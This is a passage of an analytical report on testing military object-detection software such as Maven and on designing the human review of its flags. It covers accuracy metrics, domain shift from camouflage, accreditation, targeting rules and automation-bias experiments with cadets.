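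This score is a reasonable way to rank detectors and could help an agency choose between toolkits, but it is a poor guide to what reviewers will receive. It summarises performance across many thresholds, while the agency will run the detector at only one. A detector that is excellent on cars but bad at launchers can still score well, which is a problem if the agency mainly cares about launchers. The benchmark's base rate may also differ from that of the agency's own images.

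The larger difficulty is domain shift, which occurs when a detector is used on images that differ from its training images in ways that lower its accuracy. A detector learns whatever patterns separated launchers from other things in training. If all the launchers in the training images stood on sand, the detector may rely partly on sand to identify them. Snow, haze, a low sun or a different camera can also change the result, even when a person would hardly notice the difference.

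*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. He said it performed poorly because it had the wrong training data.

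The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence score, so the measured success rate did not necessarily fall from 90 per cent to 25. Simpson did not say whether the 25 per cent was precision or recall. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions". The case does show that a change in viewpoint can ruin a detector's results while its confidence scores stay high.

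More varied training images would help, but they are hard to get. According to the same article, makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, while armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery but few pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from other angles. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones. These may improve the detector, but they are weaker as test evidence, because a synthetic launcher in snow resembles a real one only to the extent that the people who generated it understood how snow changes the image.

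Adversaries also cause domain shift on purpose. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on its bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* counted at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s with tyres on them in satellite images of the Engels-2 airbase. A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the tactic as an example of how to defeat image recognition, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane once there are tyres on its wings.

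The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats her remark as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare what is below them with stored pictures. In the quoted remark, she was talking about computer vision models more generally, and she gave no test results. The remark is good evidence that the US military takes the weakness seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how much recall falls.

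The journalists easily identified the bombers in the satellite pictures despite the tyres, and an analyst presumably could too. But if a detector selects which pictures the analyst opens, and it misses the planes because of the tyres, the analyst will not see those pictures.

Decoys cause the opposite error. Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a detector that responds to the shape of a bomber may flag them. A reviewer has a chance to reject such a flag, for instance because the painted plane casts no shadow. Human review is therefore better at catching errors caused by decoys, at least crude ones, than errors caused by camouflage.

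Retraining can restore a detector's recall, but it takes time. In June 2026, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said that the bright stripes Russia had begun painting on its military vehicles made them look unlike a classifier's training images. He added that any one paint scheme would work only briefly, until someone retrained the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Moore was less optimistic, saying that if retraining takes six months, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day.

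### The public figures for Maven

The oldest public figure for Maven's detectors, which Kraus takes from Manson's history, is from Somalia, where more than half of the detections were wrong. Precision was therefore below 50 per cent, and recall is unknown. This result is hard to judge without the base rate. It is bad if the objects were common, but a precision of 40 per cent would be rather good if they were as rare as the launchers in the desert example.

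In 2024, Bloomberg reported the best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts, from tests involving the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's analysts. Much of Maven's training data showed deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain.

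These percentages look like recall, though they could be the share of objects that each side named correctly after someone had pointed them out. The summary does not report how many false alarms either side raised. If they are recall, a detector with 60 per cent recall in the desert example would flag 12 of the 20 launchers and miss eight, while analysts who looked at every tile would find about 17.

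But analysts can't look at every tile. If they had time for only half, and launchers were spread evenly, they would find about eight, fewer than the detector. So a detector that does worse than a person on each image can still find more launchers overall, if it searches images that no one would otherwise check.

NGA now claims considerably more. Its web page about artificial intelligence, which is undated but was online in June 2026, lists objectives that NGA says Maven has helped military commands to achieve. One is to improve the accuracy of its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the models have reached that level or are still improving towards it. NGA does not give the models' precision or recall, the test conditions, or human scores for comparison.

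Figures NGA's leaders have published elsewhere mostly concern speed and volume. NGA's deputy director told Congress in March 2026 that Maven produced millions of detections and had over 30,000 active users (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). He said military commands had reported that it cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases. He also said that automated tools do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. None of these figures measures how often the detections are right.

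The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, had made a similar presentation the year before. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, he said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of a year's progress is how quickly the models produce their results. He reported that their delay had improved by 80 per cent, but speed does not show whether a model can tell a combatant from a non-combatant.

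He also mentioned that NGA receives millions of detections a day. Even at 95 per cent precision, which would be excellent, 50,000 of every million detections would be wrong.

Pierson, the former NGA director for analysis, also mentions models that outperform people at detection or classification, but her paper gives no figures and no test that others could check. Her view deserves some weight because she knew the agency's work closely, though she is arguing for faster adoption.

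NGA's claim may still be true. The 60 per cent figure is at least two years old, and image recognition has improved. The test results may exist but be classified. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, so the absence of published results is only weak evidence that the results are bad. Without published results, people outside the government cannot confirm the claim, but a legislator or auditor with the right clearance could ask for the underlying test.

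They should ask in particular how NGA established the right answers. If an analyst labels the test images and misses 16 per cent of the launchers, a detector that finds those launchers will appear to have raised false alarms. Comparing a detector with one person's labels therefore can't show that it outperforms people. The testers need more reliable answers, either from several analysts working with sharper images or from an exercise in which the testers know where every vehicle stood. The human analysts in the comparison should also have had about as much time per image as analysts get in practice, because much less or much more would skew the result.

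Even a detector that passed such a test would be better than people only at the tasks tested. SpaceNews' May 2026 report *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that algorithms are still limited in their ability to interpret context as analysts do. For example, a detector might correctly mark a truck without being able to work out what it is doing there.

### What a sound test includes

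Testers have to use images that were kept out of the detector's training, which engineers call held-out images. Choosing them at random is often not enough. Two frames taken a second apart in the same video are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the detector can appear more accurate than it would be on a new scene. Testers should therefore hold out all images from certain places and dates.

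These places should be in the region where the agency plans to use the detector, or as close to it as possible. The images should come from the sensors the agency will use there and include many empty scenes and lookalikes. A test without pipe trucks, for example, cannot reveal whether the detector mistakes them for launchers. Pierson writes that images without the object often matter as much as images with it.

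The testers should break down the results by condition, since an average may hide a failure. Suppose a test contains 1,000 launchers, 900 on sand and 100 in snow. The detector finds 855 of those on sand and 45 of those in snow. Overall recall is 90 per cent, but recall in snow is 45 per cent, and a commander who plans to use the detector in snow needs to know the second number. The testers should also report separate results for night, haze, viewing angle, camouflage and each class of object. Pierson says that results used for targeting must hold up across sensors, conditions and time.

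Each breakdown needs enough examples. If a test has only 20 launchers in snow and the detector finds 18, the estimated recall is 90 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. If it finds 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 85 to 94 per cent. The agency may not have 200 images of a rare weapon in snow, in which case the report should give the wide interval so that nobody treats the 90 per cent as precise.

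The testers also need to check the confidence scores. For example, they can take all the detections that scored around 0.9 and count how many are right. If about 90 per cent are, the scores are well calibrated at that level, and a reviewer can reasonably read 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance that the detection is right. In the Air Force test, the program's confidence was 90 per cent, but only about a quarter of its answers were right.

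Confidence scores calibrated at one base rate will be miscalibrated at another, even if the objects look exactly the same. In the earlier tables, the detector's flags were right 8 per cent of the time in open desert and 92 per cent of the time in depots. The detector calculates each score from the image alone, without accounting for how rare launchers are in the region. A similar-looking tile would get a similar score in both places, so the scores cannot match the real chances in both. Testers have to recheck the scores for each place; otherwise, the interface should not present them to reviewers as probabilities. Pierson reports that there is still little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

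Testers should repeat the full test after every retraining, because new images may improve recall for one vehicle and lower it for another while barely changing the overall score. It helps to keep one fixed test set, for comparing versions, and to add a fresh set that reflects the adversary's latest paint and equipment. No images from either set may be used in training.

In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker explained in June 2026 that the agency runs computer vision on images before analysts study them, to help analysts know which ones to look at. The agency then feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems. Correcting false alarms should improve the detector. But if the detector misses every launcher with a certain paint pattern, and analysts don't open those images for any other reason, the agency gets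 no corrections for that pattern. The detector could keep improving on the launchers it already finds while still missing the others. To detect this, someone has to label a sample of images that the software did not select, and these checks need to continue after the detector enters service.

### Test tools and accreditation

The open-source tools in the Pentagon's JATIC programme can do part of this work. With NRTK, for example, a tester can add increasing blur or other image faults to held-out images and record when recall drops. This is much cheaper than collecting real images in bad weather, but it covers only the faults that someone thought to simulate. A tool for degrading images would not have led anyone to test for tyres. Each programme also still needs labelled images of launchers, and someone has to set the numbers, such as the minimum recall, for the benchmarks that the Pentagon's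 2026 software instruction requires.

NGA has its own scheme for approving models, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), which Whitworth announced to reporters as a pilot in August 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the aim was a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable computer vision models are when agencies use them for national security. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* quotes him as saying that everyone should have the same standards for "distinction especially and accuracy, precision, etc, locational error". Locational error is the distance between where the software places an object and where it really is, and it matters a great deal if someone may fire at those coordinates.

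By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence agency. Whitworth said NGA had set criteria for a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. He promised that accreditation would be quick and repeatable and would not resemble an "onerous" authorisation to run software on a network.

A year later, according to SpaceNews, NGA had launched an accreditation campaign in which companies could validate their algorithms through a 90-day process. The article doesn't use the name AGAIM, but this appears to be the same effort. Accreditation could give companies an advantage in bidding for contracts, so they have a reason to submit to testing. They also have a reason to prepare for the particular test, so NGA should keep its test images secret and change them from time to time.

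It is less clear what accreditation guarantees. In its launch announcement, NGA (2024) defined it as an evaluation of the methods and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures. On that definition, assessors check that the developer tested the model properly. They may or may not run their own test, and the definition sets no minimum precision or recall. A developer could perhaps follow a sound procedure, record 45 per cent recall in snow on the model card, and still get accredited. That would be acceptable if everyone who later used the model read the card and did not use the model in snow. NGA does not seem to have made the cards public, so an auditor should ask for the card and compare the conditions listed on it with those where the model is now used.

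The auditor should also ask what happens to accreditation when the model changes. Whitworth said units can use GAMBLER, an NGA field system, to train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. This largely answers Moore's complaint about the tyres, but a 90-day accreditation cannot keep up with a model that changes every few days. NGA could accredit the training and testing procedure once and let units produce new models under it, which would be consistent with its own definition. The only test of the model in use would then be the unit's own, possibly run in a hurry and on few images.

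## Designing the human review

When a unit retrains its own detector in a few days and tests it on few images, nobody knows precisely how often the detector is wrong, so more depends on the people who check what it flags. Human review can take very different forms, and the material reviewers see determines which errors they can catch.

### Six designs compared

Most agencies would need to combine the designs in this table, because no single design deals well with both false alarms and misses.

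| Design | What the reviewer sees | Errors it can catch | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming flags only | The flagged object, its label and often its score | False alarms | One look per flag | Misses stay missed, and a hurried reviewer accepts whatever appears |
| Unaided look first | The image without boxes, then the flags | False alarms, and misses in any image the reviewer opens | A longer look at each image | Reviewers skip the first look, or guess that the image contains a flag |
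| Two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | The same flag, without the other reviewer's answer | One person's slips, including wrongly rejected flags | More than twice the work | The same lookalike fools everyone |
| Sampling unflagged images | Some images in which the detector flagged nothing | Misses in the sample | Large samples when the object is rare | A small sample finds nothing and gives false comfort |
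| Automatic acceptance or discarding at set thresholds | Only detections with middling scores | False alarms in the middle band | The least work | Confident errors reach no reviewer |
| Corroboration from a second kind of source | The flag beside, for example, a radar image | False alarms that depend on appearance, and misses if the other source prompts a search | Waiting for another sensor or report | The second source repeats the first, or has nothing to report |

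### Confirming flags

Google's spokesperson described the first arrangement in 2018, and CSIS describes much the same one in the Maven Smart System, whose users validate labels that other Maven software produced. This takes little of reviewers' time because they open only what the detector flags.

Even a good reviewer can produce a list with many errors. In the desert example, 10,000 tiles contained 20 launchers, and the detector correctly flagged 18 of them but also raised 200 false alarms. Suppose the reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and accepts 17 of the correct flags. The list of confirmed launchers then has 37 entries, 20 of which are not launchers. A legislator told that a person had confirmed every entry would probably not guess that more than half were wrong.

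Nor can the reviewer recover the two launchers that the detector missed. The share of launchers that survives the whole process is:

recall after review = detector's recall × share of right flags the reviewer accepts

Recall after review is the model's recall multiplied by the share of correct flags the reviewer accepts, which here is 90 per cent × 17/18, or 85 per cent. A reviewer who only confirms or rejects flags can't add objects the model missed, so this kind of review can lower recall but never raise it. Training reviewers better doesn't recover those missed objects.

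In the example of the road with three vehicles, a reviewer might by luck notice the netted launcher near the flagged truck, but only if the screen shows the whole frame. If the software crops the picture to the truck, the reviewer won't see the launcher.

Researchers who study automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, distinguish two kinds of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes errors of commission, where people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software gave no alert. Having people check only what the software flags guards against errors of commission but not errors of omission.

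The screen's design also affects what reviewers correct. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, had 120 people correct boxes that a detector had drawn on driving images. When the screen didn't mark the uncertain boxes, people tended to adjust good boxes and leave the uncertain ones alone. Coloured borders around the uncertain boxes reversed this. But the borders were based on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, so they can't direct reviewers to errors it makes with high confidence.

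### Looking before the flags appear

With an unaided look, the reviewer first sees the image without boxes and records what is in it. The flags then appear, and the reviewer can change the answer. The reviewer of the road frame would have a fair chance of spotting the netted launcher, and would form a view of the pipe truck before seeing it labeled "missile launcher".

Participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment first identified a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. An agency that uses the same order gets, without extra work, a record of how often the software's flags changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the reverse. When reviewers only confirm flags, the agency doesn't learn what they would have concluded on their own.

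At 30 seconds an image, an unaided look takes a reviewer just under two hours for the 218 flagged desert tiles and about 83 hours for all 10,000, so an agency will be tempted to require it only for flagged images. The reviewer can then catch something the software missed only if the software flagged something else in the same image. The reviewer also knows that every image contains something the software flagged. Mixing in some unflagged images prevents the reviewer from assuming this.

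The unaided look is also easy to skip. A reviewer in a hurry can enter "nothing seen" and wait for the boxes, and the look will still be logged as done. Recording how long each image stayed on the screen makes skipped looks visible.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when mistakes are accidental. Suppose two people each accept 10 per cent of the 200 false alarms, neither sees the other's answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in accepting about two false alarms and disagree about 36. If an equally good third reviewer settles the disagreements, about four more will be accepted. The total accepted falls from 20 to about six, while the number of looks rises from 218 to about 475.

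The same arrangement also protects against a reviewer wrongly rejecting correct output. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under stress.

But the calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and often they won't be. Perhaps ten of the 20 accepted false alarms are pipe trucks that anyone would take for launchers at that resolution. A second and a third reviewer will accept all ten, because the image they are looking at lacks the detail to show the difference, and 11 or 12 false alarms will remain.

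The reviewers also have to be independent in practice. If the second reviewer can see that a senior colleague has already accepted the flag, the second review may add little to the first.

### Sampling what the detector left out

Reviewers can find misses only by opening images in which the detector flagged nothing. The desert example has 9,782 such tiles, two of which contain launchers. A random sample of 500 has only about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, reviewers would have to open about 7,600 tiles, which is most of the manual search that the detector was meant to replace.

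Random sampling works much better where the object is common. Among the 10,000 depot tiles, the detector misses 200 launchers. A random sample of 500 unflagged tiles would contain about 12 of them, which is enough to show that the detector is missing launchers and to estimate roughly how many.

For rare objects, reviewers can start with detections that scored just below the threshold. Lowering the desert threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 added 300 tiles, one of which held a launcher. Reviewing those tiles would therefore find one of the two misses, while 300 random tiles would have about a 6 per cent chance of including either. Reviewers still need random tiles because an aircraft with tyres on its wings may score close to zero or get no box at all, and a search near the threshold would then miss it.

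An auditor should ask how many unflagged images the agency sampled and how it chose them. Finding no misses means very little if the sample was 500 desert tiles.

### Letting the thresholds decide

With any threshold, the software already discards detections that score below it. An agency can save more work by adding an upper threshold, above which the software accepts detections without review. People then review only the detections that score between the two thresholds.

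How well automatic acceptance works depends heavily on the base rate. At scores of 0.80 or more, the desert detector produced 14 correct detections and 30 false alarms. If the software accepts all 44, reviewers have 174 flags to check instead of 218, one fifth fewer, but 30 false alarms enter the list unseen. If reviewers let through 10 per cent of the other 170 false alarms, the list ends up with 47 false alarms, compared with 20 if they had checked every flag.

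At the depots, with the same detector and upper threshold, the software would accept about 1,400 launchers and 24 false alarms. About 98 per cent of the accepted detections would be right, and reviewers would have nearly three quarters less work. Automatic acceptance is quite reasonable there, at least for counting equipment. But if somebody used the same setting in the desert, automatic acceptance would be a bad rule, even though the software had not changed.

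Confidence scores can also be badly wrong, as they were in the Air Force test. Automatic acceptance lets the errors with the highest scores through without review. An agency should therefore use it only where recent tests on local images support it, and preferably not for anything that contributes to a target file.

NGA has partly done this. Whitworth, its director at the time, said in June 2025 that the agency was circulating some intelligence products that "no human hands" had helped to make, apparently under a standard template that labels them as such. The model card in NGA's accreditation scheme doesn't serve this purpose, because readers need to know whether anyone looked at the image behind a particular product.

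A label saying that no person has checked a detection is useful only if it stays attached. MeriTalk (2025) reports that Maven served users of more than 35 software tools at the time, and a detection copied from one tool to another could easily lose its label. An auditor can test for this by tracing a few machine-made detections to wherever they ended up. The label should also distinguish a product that nobody reviewed from one that a person could have objected to but didn't.

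### Evidence of a different kind

A reviewer who can't tell a pipe truck from a launcher in a photograph may be able to with another kind of evidence. CSIS lists drone video, radar imaging, signals intelligence and documents among the sources relevant to a targeting decision. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

Suppose the reviewer has already reduced the desert flags to 17 launchers and 20 other objects. A second source supports the identification for 80 per cent of real launchers and 5 per cent of other objects. If the agency keeps only supported entries, the list falls to about 14 launchers and one false alarm. No number of extra reviewers could do nearly as well with the same pictures. However, the agency loses about three real launchers from the list and has to wait for the second source.

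The benefit depends on the two sources making different mistakes. If the second source is a radar that also detects a long metal cylinder on wheels, the pipe trucks pass both tests. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on the revised American targeting doctrine, quotes a passage that envisages AI comparing data "from multiple platforms to corroborate veracity". Two drones carrying the same detector are two platforms, but they are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement about a truck adds little evidence.

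Corroboration can also be circular. For example, if an analyst flags a launcher and someone writes a report based on that flag, the report may appear on the map a week later as a second source. Large language models can create the same problem. According to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief at NGA told Manson that these models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Those patterns may be informative, but if the detector has mislabelled the same pipe truck as a launcher on 12 mornings, the model will turn that repeated error into a pattern of launcher activity.

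A second source can help find an object the detector missed only if it prompts someone to search for it. For example, an intercepted signal may lead an analyst to open an image tile in which the detector found nothing. If the agency consults other sources only after the detector flags something, checking them removes false alarms but does not reveal what the detector missed.

### Confirming an object and authorising force

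A reviewer who accepts a flag has decided what is in a picture, but a commander who authorises a strike has to decide whether the object is a lawful target, whether destroying it would help, and who else would be hurt. The label "launcher" would be correct even if the launcher belonged to a neutral state, stood in a museum or was parked beside a clinic.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". Accepting a label does not meet this definition, but it can become target selection in practice if a unit's procedures put forward every confirmed launcher as a proposed target unless someone objects. An official who says that a human approves every target should therefore be able to show separate record entries for the identification of the object and the decision to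 use force, and say who made each.

American forces have further checks between a target file and a strike. In target validation, the commander's staff take legal advice and decide whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They check the location against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. They also estimate how many civilians the strike might harm, based on the weapon's effects and what they know about the surroundings.

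These checks can prevent terrible mistakes, but they mostly don't address whether the object is a launcher. If the file contains a cropped image of a pipe truck labeled "missile launcher, confirmed", the staff may correctly conclude that a launcher would be a lawful target without discovering that the vehicle isn't one. Validation adds protection against misidentification only if someone goes back to the original imagery or obtains a new source.

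The no-strike list does add new evidence, but only about places. It may help reviewers spot a hospital that the detector has labelled a barracks, but it can't help with a truck on a road, because nobody lists ordinary trucks. The list may also be wrong. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The target had been checked, but against out-of-date data. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases for validating targets had the embassy's correct location.

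The estimate of civilian harm also uses new evidence about nearby buildings and people. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's published method starts from a positive identification of the target. If the staff believe the truck is a launcher, they will presumably count its driver as part of the target rather than as a civilian at risk. The original error then makes the estimate of harm too low.

According to NDTV, several targeting experts hope that more automation could help here, for example an automatic comparison with public maps that would show a person any anomaly. This is a good idea because the maps come from outside the targeting system. For each later check, an auditor can ask what the checker opened and where it came from. If five officials all opened the same cropped picture, their approvals rest on one piece of evidence.

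### What the rules require

The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. It doesn't define "appropriate" by the length of the review, the number of reviewers or the kind of evidence.

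Whether these duties apply to a system like Maven depends on what counts as a weapon system. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system, so it doesn't seem to cover a detector that searches satellite images for an analyst at NGA. But its definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems includes those that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or rank selected targets. The same detector would therefore be covered if it were built into an armed drone.

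The directive could be read more broadly. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the related equipment and services that a weapon needs, and a lawyer could argue that a platform from which users order strikes is part of that equipment. It is not clear that the Pentagon accepts this. Even if it did, software that leaves target selection to an operator would count as semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous systems from its senior-level review. The requirements on testing and interfaces would then apply to Maven, but it would not need extra approval from the most senior officials.

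The text may soon change, or may already have. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that it was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so anyone assessing a programme should ask which version applies.

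CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover targeting software as well as drones and munitions, because the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software. But its proposed definition still includes only systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is therefore not covered as long as a person clicks to approve, even if that person has little information to judge by. For image analysis, a rule about the quality of the review would be more useful than a wider definition of autonomy.

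The revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish, warns against relying too much on AI output "without human oversight". It also envisages a shift from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. Reviewers would then be closer to accepting the AI's actions by default, with a right to object. According to NDTV, the document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

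The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, apply beyond weapons but are not binding as an instruction is. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the answers of ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small group. But the answers are less surprising given that the division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

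Britain's rules apply more broadly to decision support. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including detectors that are not part of a weapon. It implements principles from 2022, under which the ministry must define how people exercise control over a system throughout its life, and the relevant people must understand its outputs. An assessor could reasonably use these principles to ask why a programme chose one review design over another, but they don't specify which design to choose. An assessor should also check for amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

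The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

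In May 2025 a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons produced a provisional text with a slightly stronger clause, which includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. To detect this bias, an agency would have to measure how its reviewers behave, for instance by comparing their answers before and after they see the flags. The text deals with autonomous weapons rather than image analysis in general.

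None of these rules appears to require reviewers to examine images without the model's help, a second person to review them, or anyone to check a sample of unflagged images. A programme could probably comply with all of the rules even if its reviewers only confirmed the model's flags.

### Should the machine look first?

Pierson, the former NGA director for analysis, wants machine-first detection to be the normal practice. Software would do the first pass over all imagery, and an agency would scan by hand only when a case demands it, and would have to justify doing so each time. In her view people should spend their effort on meaning, intent and consequences, since machines sort images faster and more consistently.

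She thinks analysts still check by hand largely because of their incentives. Agencies train and reward them for making their own judgements and hold them responsible for mistakes, so they have little to gain by trusting a detector. Agencies also expect software to be accurate, explainable and hard to deceive all at once, which is more than they expect of people. She argues that adversaries who automate will detect movements sooner.

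Her main parallel is radiology, where the most effective uses of AI have software make the first pass and leave the diagnosis to doctors. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. An analyst who receives only flagged tiles can't check the others, whereas a radiologist can normally look at the whole of a marked scan. Doctors also often learn of a missed tumour because the patient comes back, but a launcher that the detector missed may drive away without the analyst ever finding out.

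The serious objection to machine-first detection is that people who see only flags have no way to notice what the software misses, and over the years they may also lose the skill of searching an image unaided. Pierson's exception doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to recognise that a case needs manual scanning, and if the detector has missed the launcher, its output gives them no reason to do so.

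Her proposal partly addresses this by having software detect changes as well as objects, comparing new images with an established baseline. A new shape under a net could then attract attention even if the object detector can't identify it. But software would still determine what people see, and change detection would also miss some things, such as a vehicle that was already there when the agency set the baseline.

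She also recommends holding commanders accountable for outcomes instead of process. That may work when a false alarm leads to a strike on the wrong vehicle, because somebody will probably find out. It works badly for misses, because commanders can't be held accountable for outcomes nobody knows about.

The usual reply to the objection is that nobody can watch all the footage anyway. The figures for Maxar's satellites make this a strong reply. Machine-first detection takes nothing away from the reviewer when no person would have opened the imagery.

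Even if analysts can't look at every image, they can check a sample that includes images the detector didn't flag. If keeping up with Maxar's whole output would take 20,000 to 30,000 analysts, looking at one image in a thousand would take 20 to 30. A sample that small would seldom find a rare launcher by chance, so the agency would have to concentrate it on places where a miss would do the most harm. It would still be enough to reveal that a detector had stopped recognising something common.

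Pierson is probably right that machines should look first at most imagery. The case is weaker where analysts still watch everything, such as a single camera over a convoy, because having machines look first would remove a search that people now do. An agency could reasonably adopt her default for wide-area searches and keep having analysts look unaided for those narrower tasks.

She also recommends that satellites process and filter images in orbit, which reduces how much they have to transmit and gets warnings to the ground sooner. This would make the sample harder to keep, because nobody on the ground can sample unflagged images if a satellite sends down only those its detector has flagged. The designers would have to make the satellite transmit a random selection of unflagged images too, and reserve the capacity for them before launch.

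## How well reviewers catch the software's errors

Whichever design an agency chooses, its reviewers will sometimes accept wrong flags and reject correct ones. Automation bias makes the first mistake more likely, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is right, can cause the second. No agency appears to have published how often the people who review Maven's detections make either mistake, so the evidence comes from experiments on military cadets, online workers and doctors.

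### Cadets identifying aircraft

The closest military evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment with 236 cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Each participant saw an aircraft and had to decide from its wing taper, wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

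The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with advice from the supposed algorithm, because nobody could check the answer from the picture in the harder rounds. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9 per cent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

Those percentages understate the bias because they include rounds in which the advice was right, about half of the total, and right advice can't cause this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These estimates are more useful to an auditor who wants to know how often a wrong suggestion gets through. They still understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because they include rounds in which the participant's first answer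 was already wrong. If 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers were right, as their practice answers were, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 per cent of the right ones.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians', but participants probably rejected correct advice much less often than that. A round counted as aversion if the advice was correct and the participant did not switch to it. The totals suggest that this included rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and the advice agreed. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, so the 229 rounds counted as aversion would be nearly nine in ten of those. Cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly on their own, so in most of the 229 there was probably no disagreement. Kahn and colleagues themselves caution that the measure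 can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. It is therefore weak evidence about how often reviewers would reject a correct flag.

The evidence on automation bias is better, though it doesn't show why the cadets did well. Civilians identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing between two answers would give 50, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better than the civilians after adjustment for practice scores, but West Point selects its students as well as training them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of selection and training.

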